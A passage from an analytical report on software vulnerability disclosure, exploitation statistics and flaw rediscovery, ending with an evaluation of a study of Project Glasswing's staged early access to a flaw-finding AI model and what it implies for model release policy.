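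Smaller projects can be slow even when a flaw is public. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) followed 53 publicly reported flaws in MCP servers, which connect language models to other software. Maintainers treated 33 of them as a high priority. The flaws they fixed took 37 days on average, and the rest had been open for 92 days on average when the study ended. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an older study of 1,396 reports about Python packages, in which 41% of the flaws got a fix only after publication, with a median delay of two months. Many of these maintainers are volunteers with no customers to lose, which probably explains why publicity affects them less than it affects Microsoft.

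Hurried patches may also break systems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies that suggest this is happening, though the link is not yet certain. If hurried patches are the cause, measuring only the time to a fix will make tight deadlines look better than they are.

### What a model's release date can do

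On balance, the evidence suggests that a credible deadline makes large vendors write patches faster. The evidence about volunteers and the companies that have to install the patches is much weaker. A fixed release date for a model that finds flaws could have the same effect, but only on vendors who know which of their flaws the model exposes.

Suppose a developer announces in March that it will publish a model's weights in June. A vendor reading the announcement learns only that its products may be at risk, which was already true. It has no list of flaws to fix and no particular reason to think it will be hit harder than its competitors, so the announcement gives it no useful warning. If the developer instead runs the model on the vendor's software and privately sends it the results in March, the vendor has the same amount of time but can use it to fix specific flaws.

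If vendors fixed flaws at the speed shown in Project Zero's 2026 figures, a developer that reported 100 flaws and released the model 90 days later would leave about 20 unfixed. Releasing it after 60 days would leave about 57, and after 30 days about 79. These estimates are probably optimistic, because Project Zero mostly deals with large vendors and sends them unusually good reports. The developer would also miss flaws that other people could find with the same model and more computing power.

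It also matters whether the release date is fixed. If a developer promised to hold the model back until vendors had patched everything it found, a vendor could postpone the release by working slowly and would have little reason to hurry. A firm date avoids this, but at a greater risk than Project Zero takes. If a vendor misses Project Zero's deadline, the public learns about one flaw, but once a model is released, anyone with the weights can search for all the flaws that remain, and the developer can't take the weights back.

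A developer could reduce that risk by setting a firm date for publishing the individual flaws and deciding separately when to release the model. Vendors would still have a deadline, and the developer could check how many flaws they had fixed before taking the irreversible step of releasing the model.

The developer of a hate-speech generator could likewise send platforms samples that get past their filters and set a deadline for retraining. The developer of a reversed toxicity predictor would have hardly anyone to notify.

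## Measurements of attacks and rediscovery around disclosure

A disclosure deadline may get vendors to write patches sooner, but publication also tells attackers about the flaw. Whether users are safer depends on how many attackers use the information, how quickly they use it, and whether they would have found the flaw anyway. Researchers have used decoy machines, antivirus records and catalogues of exploited flaws to count attacks. They know much less about how often attackers find the same flaws independently.

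### Attacks on decoy machines

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so almost any connection to it is suspicious. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from 14 honeypots running Windows, Linux, Solaris and OpenBSD. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and looked for attacks on each during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They identified attacks by comparing the recorded traffic with published signatures, which are patterns that reveal an attempt to exploit a particular flaw.

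Because the traffic had been stored, the team could also count attacks made on a flaw before it was published. They compared how attacks changed as flaws went from secret to public and from unpatched to patched, and analysed the data in three ways. The figures are changes in the number of attacks per machine per day.

| Event | Simple comparison | Regression | Regression that allows for elapsed time |
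|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 | Sharp rise, then a slow decline |
| The vendor patches a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | +0.17 | Sharp fall, then a slow rise |
| The vendor patches a secret flaw, which makes it public | +0.25 | +0.28 | Spike, then a decline |

All three methods show more attacks after a vendor patches a secret flaw, but their results differ for flaws that are already public. Because attackers' interest in a flaw changes with time, Arora and colleagues rely on the last method and conclude that patching a known flaw reduces attacks.

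The simple comparison seems to contain an arithmetic error. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in one period to 0.28 in the next, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. When recalculated from the table's averages, the effect of publication drops to about 0.27, and patching a known flaw has almost no effect. The regressions use the underlying data, so the error shouldn't affect them.

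The estimated effect sizes are doubtful in any case, because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. The last regression implies that patching a known flaw prevents about 31 attacks per machine per day, which is hard to believe when the average flaw attracted less than one. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at particular organisations, and they record attempts rather than damage. The most useful result is the spike in attacks after a secret flaw's patch, though its direction is more reliable than its size.

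### Why a patch can teach attackers

Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see how a patch changed the faulty code. If the new version rejects file names longer than 256 characters, an attacker can guess that the old version mishandles long names, and knows which part of the program to test. A public warning without a patch may say only that a malformed file can crash the program.

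In the honeypot records, the first attack came 16 days after publication on average if there was a patch and 40 days after if there wasn't. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that patches help attackers write exploits. The difference could also arise because attackers prefer the kinds of flaw that vendors patch at once.

This would explain why the two kinds of patch have different effects. When a patch fixes a secret flaw, attackers learn that the flaw exists and where it is. If the flaw is already public, they learn less from the patch, and each user who installs it removes a target. Either way, attackers gain only because many users are slow to install patches.

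Staged access to a model that finds flaws can also help attackers. Vendors with early access will issue many patches, which may reveal flaws that attackers didn't know about. Customers who install the patches promptly are safer, but those who don't could be worse off than if nobody had looked for the flaws. The model's developer can reduce this risk by giving access first to vendors whose software updates automatically.

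### Before and after disclosure on real computers

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) studied real computers instead of decoys. They used the antivirus company Symantec's log of programs downloaded on 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share it. They started with flaws that were already public, identified malware that exploited them, and searched the log for the earliest copy. They counted an attack as zero-day if someone had downloaded the malware before the flaw became public.

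"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) identified 18 zero-days from 2008 to 2011, 11 of which had not previously been known to be zero-days. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 30 months in the longest case. Before disclosure, attacks using 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of between two and 100,000.

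Attackers therefore exploited flaws that were still secret, but attacks on most flaws were rare until disclosure because only a few attackers knew about them. Each of the few early victims may still have suffered more than later ones, since attackers tend to save secret exploits for valuable targets.

The largest increases probably overstate the general effect of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. They also studied only flaws for which attackers already had a working exploit, and attackers have more work to do after disclosure when nobody has exploited the flaw yet. But their method missed about eight known zero-days a year, including some used in highly targeted attacks, so zero-days were more common than their count suggests.

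### Counting flaws and counting attacks

Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, collected attacks with a much larger set of decoys. They rented about 300 Amazon cloud servers at a time and replaced each after roughly ten minutes with one at a new address. They covered 5 million addresses between March 2021 and March 2023. The servers accepted connections and recorded what visitors sent, but never replied.

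The team then searched the recordings for attacks that matched signatures from the network company Cisco, including attacks that arrived before Cisco had written the signature. After discarding signatures that gave false alarms, they had 146,000 attempts to exploit 63 flaws. The results look very different depending on whether one counts flaws or attempts.

| | Share of flaws, judged by the first attack | Share of all attack attempts |
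|---|---|---|
| Attack came after the flaw was public | 90% | 99% |
| Attack came after Cisco had a rule to block it | 56% | 95% |

For 44% of the flaws, the first attack came before a rule existed to stop it, but these early attacks made up only 5% of the attempts. The first column matters more to an organisation that attackers would pick first, such as a bank or a ministry, while the second is closer to what an ordinary company experiences.

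The 95% is also a best case, because Pauley and colleagues assume that everyone installs each new rule immediately. People who don't pay for Cisco's rules get them 30 days later, and half of the attempts that no rule would have blocked came within 30 days of publication.

Cisco usually wrote its rule within days of publication, apparently because nobody had told it about the flaw beforehand. The team estimated that if vendors had warned Cisco in time, the share of flaws with a rule before the first attack would have risen from just over half to 65%. This is a reason to include makers of detection tools in an early-access programme for a model that finds flaws, since they can block attacks on customers who haven't installed the patch yet. The finding covers only attacks that arrive over the network, and these rules won't stop a malicious file on a memory stick.

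### Exploited flaws in 2025 and 2026

The security company VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists another 495 for the first half of 2026. The table, calculated from both reports' counts, shows how long each flaw's CVE had been public when the first evidence of exploitation appeared.

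| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The share of flaws exploited by day 31 after publication hardly changed, at 38% for the 2025 flaws and 39% for the 2026 ones. The share exploited on or before publication fell from 28.96% to 23.43%, which suggests that attackers slowed down. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. That suggests attackers sped up, but the median fell at least partly because old flaws made up a smaller share of the new entries.

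VulnCheck warns that exploitation "on or before publication" isn't always a zero-day attack. A vendor may quietly patch a flaw long before anyone gives it a CVE. Sometimes people assign a CVE because they have seen attacks, so exploitation necessarily comes before publication. VulnCheck itself issued the CVEs for 81 of the 884 flaws.

The 495 flaws equal about 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Nearly a third of the 495 had been public for more than a year, so this percentage is not the share of new flaws that attackers exploited. The ratio fell even though newly exploited flaws grew by 10% over the previous half-year, because published CVEs grew by 45%.

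Older estimates are much higher. Attackers tried to exploit 13% of the flaws in the honeypot study, and *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites research that puts the exploited share at about 15%, though lower for recent flaws. Part of the difference is that flaws that have been public for years have had longer to attract an attack than those from this spring. Recent CVEs probably also include more flaws in obscure software that few attackers care about.

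Even a correct share would be a poor measure of harm, because one flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than all the others that a model finds. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* also describes an analysis of 20 zero-days in which two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for a few dozen.

### How the mean can be minus seven days

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), published by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. Mandiant's figure for 2018 was 63 days. The 2025 estimate seems to contradict VulnCheck's figure. However, a negative mean does not show that attackers exploit most flaws before vendors can fix them.

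An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose vendors patch 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit ten of them. Attacks on eight of the ten start 10 days after the patch, and attacks on the other two start 75 days before it.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean time to exploit | −7 days |
| Median time to exploit | +10 days |
| Exploited flaws attacked before the patch | 20% |
| All flaws that attackers exploited | 1% |

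All four numbers are correct. The mean excludes the 990 flaws that nobody exploited, and two long-running zero-day attacks are enough to make it negative. A fall from 63 days to −7 might therefore mean that ordinary attackers have become much faster, that zero-days make up more of the cases, or both.

The two companies also measure from different starting points, Mandiant from the patch and VulnCheck from the CVE. Their samples differ too. Mandiant's report draws on break-ins the company investigated, including many by spies who target network equipment. VulnCheck collects evidence from over a hundred organisations, and a third of its 2026 entries are for website software such as WordPress plugins.

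A developer deciding on a release needs both kinds of number. A mean below zero shows that for some of the worst flaws, only finding them before attackers did would have helped, which favours giving defenders a capable model early. The 1.4% suggests that attackers would never have exploited most of the flaws such a model finds. But the rate is low partly because reliable exploits take a lot of work to write, and a released model could do that work. A developer therefore can't assume the rate will stay low once attackers have the model.

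Kutscher reports that exploits of software flaws started 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Many others began with a deceptive phone call or with access that another criminal group had already gained. A model that finds flaws would make little difference to those.

### Flaws credited to AI

VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI tools, using one list from Berkeley and another that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity compiled. It found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), including one of the 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing. VulnCheck concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than other flaws.

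The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed set of flaws, while the 1.4% includes old flaws that attackers only recently began to exploit. With 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

A bigger problem is that both lists contain only flaws that somebody reported. Attackers who find a flaw with AI don't seek credit for it, and if defenders notice the attack, they will probably record it as an ordinary zero-day. The figure is therefore some evidence that reporting AI-found flaws hasn't yet caused a wave of attacks on them, but it can't show how many flaws attackers are finding with AI.

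### Late evidence and interested counters

All the recent figures will change, because people often learn of an attack months or years after it happened. The delay affects the figures for flaws published in 2026 most, because evidence has had the least time to appear. VulnCheck expects its counts for recent flaws to grow and says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will eventually catch up with the rise in CVEs.

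Official lists can also be slow to add flaws that are already under attack. Pauley and colleagues compared the dates of the attacks they recorded with the dates in the catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. For half of the flaws that appeared in both, their servers had recorded attacks more than 30 days before CISA added the flaw. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because CISA started its catalogue partway through the study.

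The counts also depend on who is cataloguing flaws. VulnCheck links much of the growth since 2024 in the count of exploited flaws to a few firms that began issuing large numbers of CVEs for WordPress plugins. Attackers may have been exploiting such plugins just as often before.

The companies that count attacks have a commercial interest in the results. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the web version of VulnCheck's report, ends by inviting readers to try the company's paid data, which helps customers choose what to patch first. VulnCheck benefits if people believe that only a few flaws matter and that good data can identify them. Mandiant sells help after break-ins, so it benefits if people are alarmed about attacks.

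This is a reason to check the definitions, but not to dismiss the numbers. VulnCheck offers a free version of its catalogue, so outsiders can examine the entries. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would be unlikely to say that.

### Whether someone else will find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that this happens so rarely that reporting flaws may do more harm than good.

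Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Disclosing it, even with a patch, leads to attacks on people who are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of these public attacks *C*ₚᵤᵦ. If the researcher stays silent, there is no cost unless attackers find the flaw themselves, which happens with probability *p*. They then exploit it privately, at a cost of *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ, until someone notices and the public attacks follow anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

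*p* × (*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ

*p* has to be above 80% if private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, but only above 20% if they do four times as much.

Rescorla thought that *p* was small. He assumed that people find flaws in random order, so a program that yields flaws at a steady rate for years must contain a great many, and two people will seldom find the same one. He examined 1,391 flaws discovered between 1997 and 2002 and found no clear evidence that discovery slowed as programs aged. The interpretation most favourable to disclosure was that people find half of a program's flaws in about two and a half years.

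He also considered what would happen if attackers eventually found every flaw. Silence would still postpone the damage, and people usually prefer later harm to earlier harm. At a discount rate of 3% a year, he valued the postponed damage at 89% of the same damage done immediately, which makes disclosure worthwhile if private attacks do at least 12% as much damage as public ones. At a rate of 12%, those figures become 66% and 52%.

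The assumption of random order is the weak point, because people who look for flaws use similar tools, examine the same popular programs and read about the same new techniques. Thor Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) examined both parts of the argument. He dated the flaws in one version of the operating system OpenBSD more carefully and found signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking, though a later analysis with more data suggested a slower decline. He also studied patch announcements and flaw reports for Microsoft products and found that different people often discovered the same flaw independently within a fairly short time.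 His evidence supports setting deadlines for vendors, since an attacker may soon find a flaw that an honest researcher has already found.

In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017) used public bug records and estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are found by at least two people within a year.

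Both studies could be right. RAND could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made the flaw public, so it missed any attacker who found the flaw and kept quiet. *Taking Stock* relied on records of software that many people were examining at once, where duplicate discoveries are more likely.

If other people rediscover secret flaws at a steady rate of 5.7% a year, they would find about 14 of 1,000 within 90 days. At 20% a year, they would find about 54. On either estimate, 90 days of secrecy was fairly safe in 2017 for any one flaw, but not for a collection of 1,000.

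### Has AI made rediscovery more common?

Anthropic cited more frequent duplicate discoveries as a reason for shortening its disclosure window, but nobody seems to have published a current rate to compare with the 2017 rates. There are good reasons to expect an increase. If two teams each find 50 of the 1,000 flaws in a piece of software at random, a flaw found by one team has a 5% chance of being found by the other. If AI lets each team find 500, the chance rises to 50%. Teams that use the same model will probably overlap more, because the model will tend to find the same flaws each time.

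A larger supply of flaws would lower the rediscovery rate. If the software contains 10,000 flaws, two teams that each find 500 at random would again overlap by 5%. The rate may therefore have risen a lot for flaws that current models find easily and much less for the rest.

A developer that is already comparing its unreleased model with the best free one could measure rediscovery by running both on the same code and counting the flaws that both find. If the free model finds 60% of the flaws that the unreleased model finds, attackers can already find those flaws, and withholding the unreleased model protects at most the other 40%. The affected vendors need to fix the shared 60% first.

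Most flaws in the 2017 studies went at least a year without anyone else finding them, but competitors usually match a model's abilities much sooner. The better guide to withholding a model is therefore Rescorla's case in which attackers eventually find every flaw, so keeping a flaw secret only delays the damage.

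## A natural experiment in early access for selected firms

If withholding a model mainly gives defenders more time, the value of doing so depends on how they use that time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, and kept it from the public. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, treats this as a natural experiment, an event the researcher didn't arrange that changed conditions for one group but not another. Mosk's study seems to be the most direct test of staged access so far.

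### Project Glasswing

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are the operating-system makers Microsoft, Apple and Google, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network company Cisco, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations and offered up to $100 million in free usage. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

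Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's security skill to a general ability to understand and change complex software, and Anthropic did not build the model for hacking. Glasswing is therefore a close but imperfect comparison for releasing a defensive model trained on exploits. It can show how selected defenders use a dangerous capability, but not what training on harmful material adds to that capability.

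The partners were not a random sample. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States, and together they make much of the world's most widely used software. IBM joined in May. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it thought it could offer a head start of roughly that length.

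A week later Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic routed cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model. Glasswing members got Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, under the name Mythos 5. The US government then suspended access to both models for about three weeks, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). From June onwards, a study of Glasswing therefore measures the effect of membership in a changing programme more than the effect of one model.

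### How the comparison works

Mosk uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Counting flaws before and after the launch would not be enough, because AI tools were improving for everyone. The table, calculated from his figures, illustrates the method.

| Flaws published per month | Six months before launch | After launch | Growth |
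|---|---|---|---|
| Average Glasswing firm | 29.2 | 115.5 | 3.96 times |
| All Chinese firms together | 157.2 | 192.7 | 1.23 times |

If the Glasswing firms would otherwise have grown at the Chinese rate, then access multiplied their disclosures by 3.96/1.23, or about 3.2.

Mosk's main estimate is more cautious. It gives each firm's growth equal weight, whereas Microsoft and Google dominate the averages in the table. Together they published about two thirds of the group's flaws between June and September. In simplified form, the model is

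log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a given month. The firm effect allows for the fact that Microsoft always publishes more than a small router maker. The month effect captures whatever changed for everybody. Access is 1 if the firm had the model that month and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with access.

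The treated group is the twelve launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at launch or later. Mosk also tests adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too. They had only 10 recorded flaws in the whole year, and including them doesn't change the result.

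Another comparison uses 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and several banks. It stops in May 2026 because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in the June expansion.

### More than twice as many flaws

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month. The uncertainty is large because there are only 13 treated firms, and the estimated range is 40% to 240% using a method designed for small groups. Leaving out any one firm doesn't change the estimate much. When the model gives large firms more weight, the estimate is that disclosures tripled.

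The extra flaws included serious ones. The number with an above-median damage rating rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, and the number that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password about doubled. The extra flaws also do not appear to be old reports that the firms had held back. A vendor usually reserves a CVE number once it has confirmed a flaw, and the median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change.

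Mosk also tests whether disclosures at the Glasswing firms were already growing faster than at other firms before the launch. He finds no effect when he sets the launch date a year earlier. When he gives the Glasswing firms their own growth trend from January 2024, the estimated increase is still about 100%. Disclosures began to rise in March, which fits Anthropic's statement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The gap was widest from June onwards.

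### How much of this was Mythos Preview?

The firms' own security teams account for only about a third of the rise. The average Glasswing firm published 4 internally found flaws a month before access and 32 afterwards, which is strong evidence that the model helped. But reports from outsiders rose more in absolute terms, from 18 to 54.

Some of those outsiders also had the model, because partners such as Google look for flaws in other companies' products. That can't explain all of the increase in outside reports, because reports from individuals with no stated employer also tripled, growing 75% more than similar reports about Chinese products, and most of these people presumably had only public models. Mosk finds that the increase came mostly from people who had no recorded finds in 2024. Cheap public AI may have got them started, in which case some of the 120% would have happened without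 Glasswing.

Access to Anthropic's ordinary models could also explain part of the gap, since Chinese firms couldn't use those either. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two months before the launch. When Mosk allows for a separate change from that date, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from about 120% to 63%, with a margin of error from 3% to 158%. He correctly concludes that an effect remains, but it is little more than half the headline figure. This adjustment may go too far, because it attributes the effect of early Mythos use in March to Opus 4.6. The adjustment makes little difference in the version that gives large firms more weight.

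The comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms gives an increase of only 40%, and the standard margin of error just includes zero. Mosk assumes that none of these firms had the model before June, but at least seven did. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported on 10 April that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing it. Zscaler (2026) announced on 21 April that it had access. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 18 May, describes running the model on more than fifty of the company's code repositories. Oracle had access to both the model and OpenAI's restricted security models.

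Oracle matters most here, because its disclosures rose from 28 a month to 67 in April and May. Treating a firm that had the model as if it didn't makes the model look less effective, so the true effect in this comparison is probably above 40%. The banks matter less, since they publish no flaws in either period. However, including firms that never publish flaws raises the estimate, because it makes disclosures in the comparison group appear unchanged.

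A similar problem affects the Chinese group, where most of the 267 firms publish less than one flaw a month. A firm that usually publishes nothing can hardly show steady percentage growth, so a worldwide increase could look like a Glasswing effect in the formula's results. Mosk's checks mostly resolve this. When the comparison includes only the 27 largest or best-known Chinese firms, the increase is still about 90%, and the version that weights large firms more heavily doesn't have the problem.

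### Could China have changed the result?

Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to the government within two days and bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. A stable difference in rules doesn't bias the comparison, because the method measures only changes. But if Chinese authorities had responded to Glasswing by holding back flaws, the Glasswing firms would appear to have gained when they hadn't.

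Mosk reasons that such an order would have been easiest to enforce on Chinese vendors. Foreign bodies could still have published flaws that outside researchers sent them, so their share of the total would have risen. Instead, it fell from 63% to 61%, while the vendors' own publications rose from 46 to 62 a month. More independent researchers also received credit for flaws in Chinese products after the launch. This is good evidence against a general clampdown. The authorities could still have kept a few valuable flaws out of public databases, since a few would hardly affect a count of nearly 200 a month.

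The deeper problem is that the two groups make different products. The router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK account for more than 40% of the flaws in Chinese products in the study year. It isn't obvious that, without Glasswing, the number of flaws in home routers would have grown at the same rate as the number in Windows or Chrome, and checking the effect of Chinese disclosure rules can't settle that question.

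### Fixes kept pace, as far as anyone can see

Mosk measures repair using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records the date of each report. These reports provide a steady supply of flaws that doesn't depend on what Mythos Preview found. The time Glasswing firms took to fix these flaws changed little relative to other vendors. If anything, they got faster, and the data rule out a relative slowdown of more than about 13%. The change in the share of flaws fixed within 90 days is far less certain, and could be anything from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 55.

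The Linux distributions that pass fixes on to their users, such as Debian and Ubuntu, also kept up. Their security teams had no access to the model, but their median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw stayed at one day.

Both measures leave out flaws that are still secret. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from his 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups, but the difference is so large that many flaws must have been waiting for someone to check or fix them. Anthropic says progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws, so stable fix times may again be hiding a growing backlog.

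Nor can Mosk see whether users installed the fixes, so he can't tell how many of them the extra patches protected.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the Glasswing firms gained access, attackers exploited 1.4% of their flaws within a month of publication. After they gained access, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from Mosk's standard errors.

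| Share of published flaws | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | −0.9 (−1.8 to −0.1) | −0.6 (−1.7 to +0.4) |
| Exploited within three months | −0.8 (−1.8 to +0.3) | −1.2 (−2.2 to −0.2) |
| Already exploited when published | −0.8 (−1.6 to −0.1) | −0.9 (−1.6 to −0.1) |

The Chinese comparison is weak for this purpose because it rests on very few cases. Attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of publication, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes much longer to appear, a median of 175 days. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

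Even if the decline is real, it doesn't mean that anyone prevented an attack. By Mosk's count, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, while their total disclosures rose from about 343 a month to about 675 in April and May. That rise alone would lower the exploited share from 1.9% to 1.0%, which accounts for about three quarters of the 1.2-point fall in the table. The rest is well within the margin of error.

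The fall in the percentage of zero-days has the same explanation. People discover many zero-days because they notice an attack, whereas a model that reads code mostly finds flaws that nobody is using yet. Adding thousands of these unused flaws to the total lowers the percentage of zero-days without reducing their number. If Glasswing had led firms to fix flaws before attackers used them, the number of zero-days should have fallen, but Mosk finds no clear change. He argues that a fall could take time to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used that summer. The firms also had only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in six months.

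More reassuringly, doubling the number of disclosures didn't visibly cause more attacks. This was despite the added flaws scoring as high as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rising by about two thirds. Attacks may not have risen because attackers can only work on a limited number of flaws at once.

Mosk's statement that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks is also too broad. It holds for the total number of attacks within three months, but not for attacks that began only after publication, which are the ones that disclosure might cause. His estimate for those is consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a threefold rise.

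### The comparison that nobody can make

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and as far as anyone knows, attackers never had it. The study can therefore estimate what defenders gained from the model, but it cannot estimate what the public gained from restricting access, because it has no open release to compare against.

This limits what we can conclude from the results about staged access. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, Microsoft and Google could have used them to find the same flaws. Attackers and Chinese vendors would also have had the model, and attacks might have risen sharply or hardly at all. The rise in disclosures is a good reason to give defenders such a model early, but the case for excluding others requires evidence about attackers.

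The study also can't separate the model's effect from that of the rest of the programme. Partners received free usage and shared methods with one another, and they already had large security teams. A small company that received only the weights would probably find fewer flaws and fix them more slowly. Membership was public, which gave the partners some reason to show results, and most of them decide for themselves which flaws in their products get a CVE.

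### Outside researchers looked elsewhere

Large software companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, usually through bug bounty programs. Independent researchers did not get Mythos Preview but now had to compete with security teams that had it. Mosk follows 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and measures how much of each person's work that year was on Glasswing firms' products.

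After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them than expected, based on a comparison with researchers who had no such history. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws as expected in other non-Chinese firms' products. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they seem to have switched to other software rather than stopped looking for flaws.

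The drop among the 981 researchers who had specialised in Glasswing products is small, at about one fewer report per person every two years. Across the whole group, that is roughly 43 fewer a month, while total outside reports to the Glasswing firms grew by more than 450. Reports from newcomers far more than made up for the drop, so it does not mean that Glasswing drove outsiders away.

The 57% estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 7% to 80%, and some of the fall may have nothing to do with Glasswing. The specialists' reports on these products were already declining gradually during 2025. A person who had an unusually good 2024 will tend to find less later, whatever competitors do. Much of the move to other software came after the June expansion, when public models had also improved.

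Still, if the effect is real, it helps with a weakness of staged access, because firms outside the programme got some extra attention from skilled people whom the model had displaced. Nobody planned this, though, and only firms that had a way to receive and act on reports got it.

### The firms left out

Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control, since a private company decided which countries' firms could use a strategic technology. Firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to the excluded Chinese firms. The Chinese firms had domestic AI models, so the difference reflects the gap between a leading model and a weaker one.

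Excluding a vendor leaves its customers exposed wherever they live, so the division doesn't follow borders as neatly as the comparison with export controls implies. An office in Shanghai that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's patches. TP-Link is one of the firms in Mosk's Chinese group, so a family in Ohio with a TP-Link router gets nothing from Glasswing.

Friendly countries were also left out at first. In April, when several large American banks were already testing the model, Starling Insights cited a Reuters report that senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European bank with access. The June expansion partly corrected this. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

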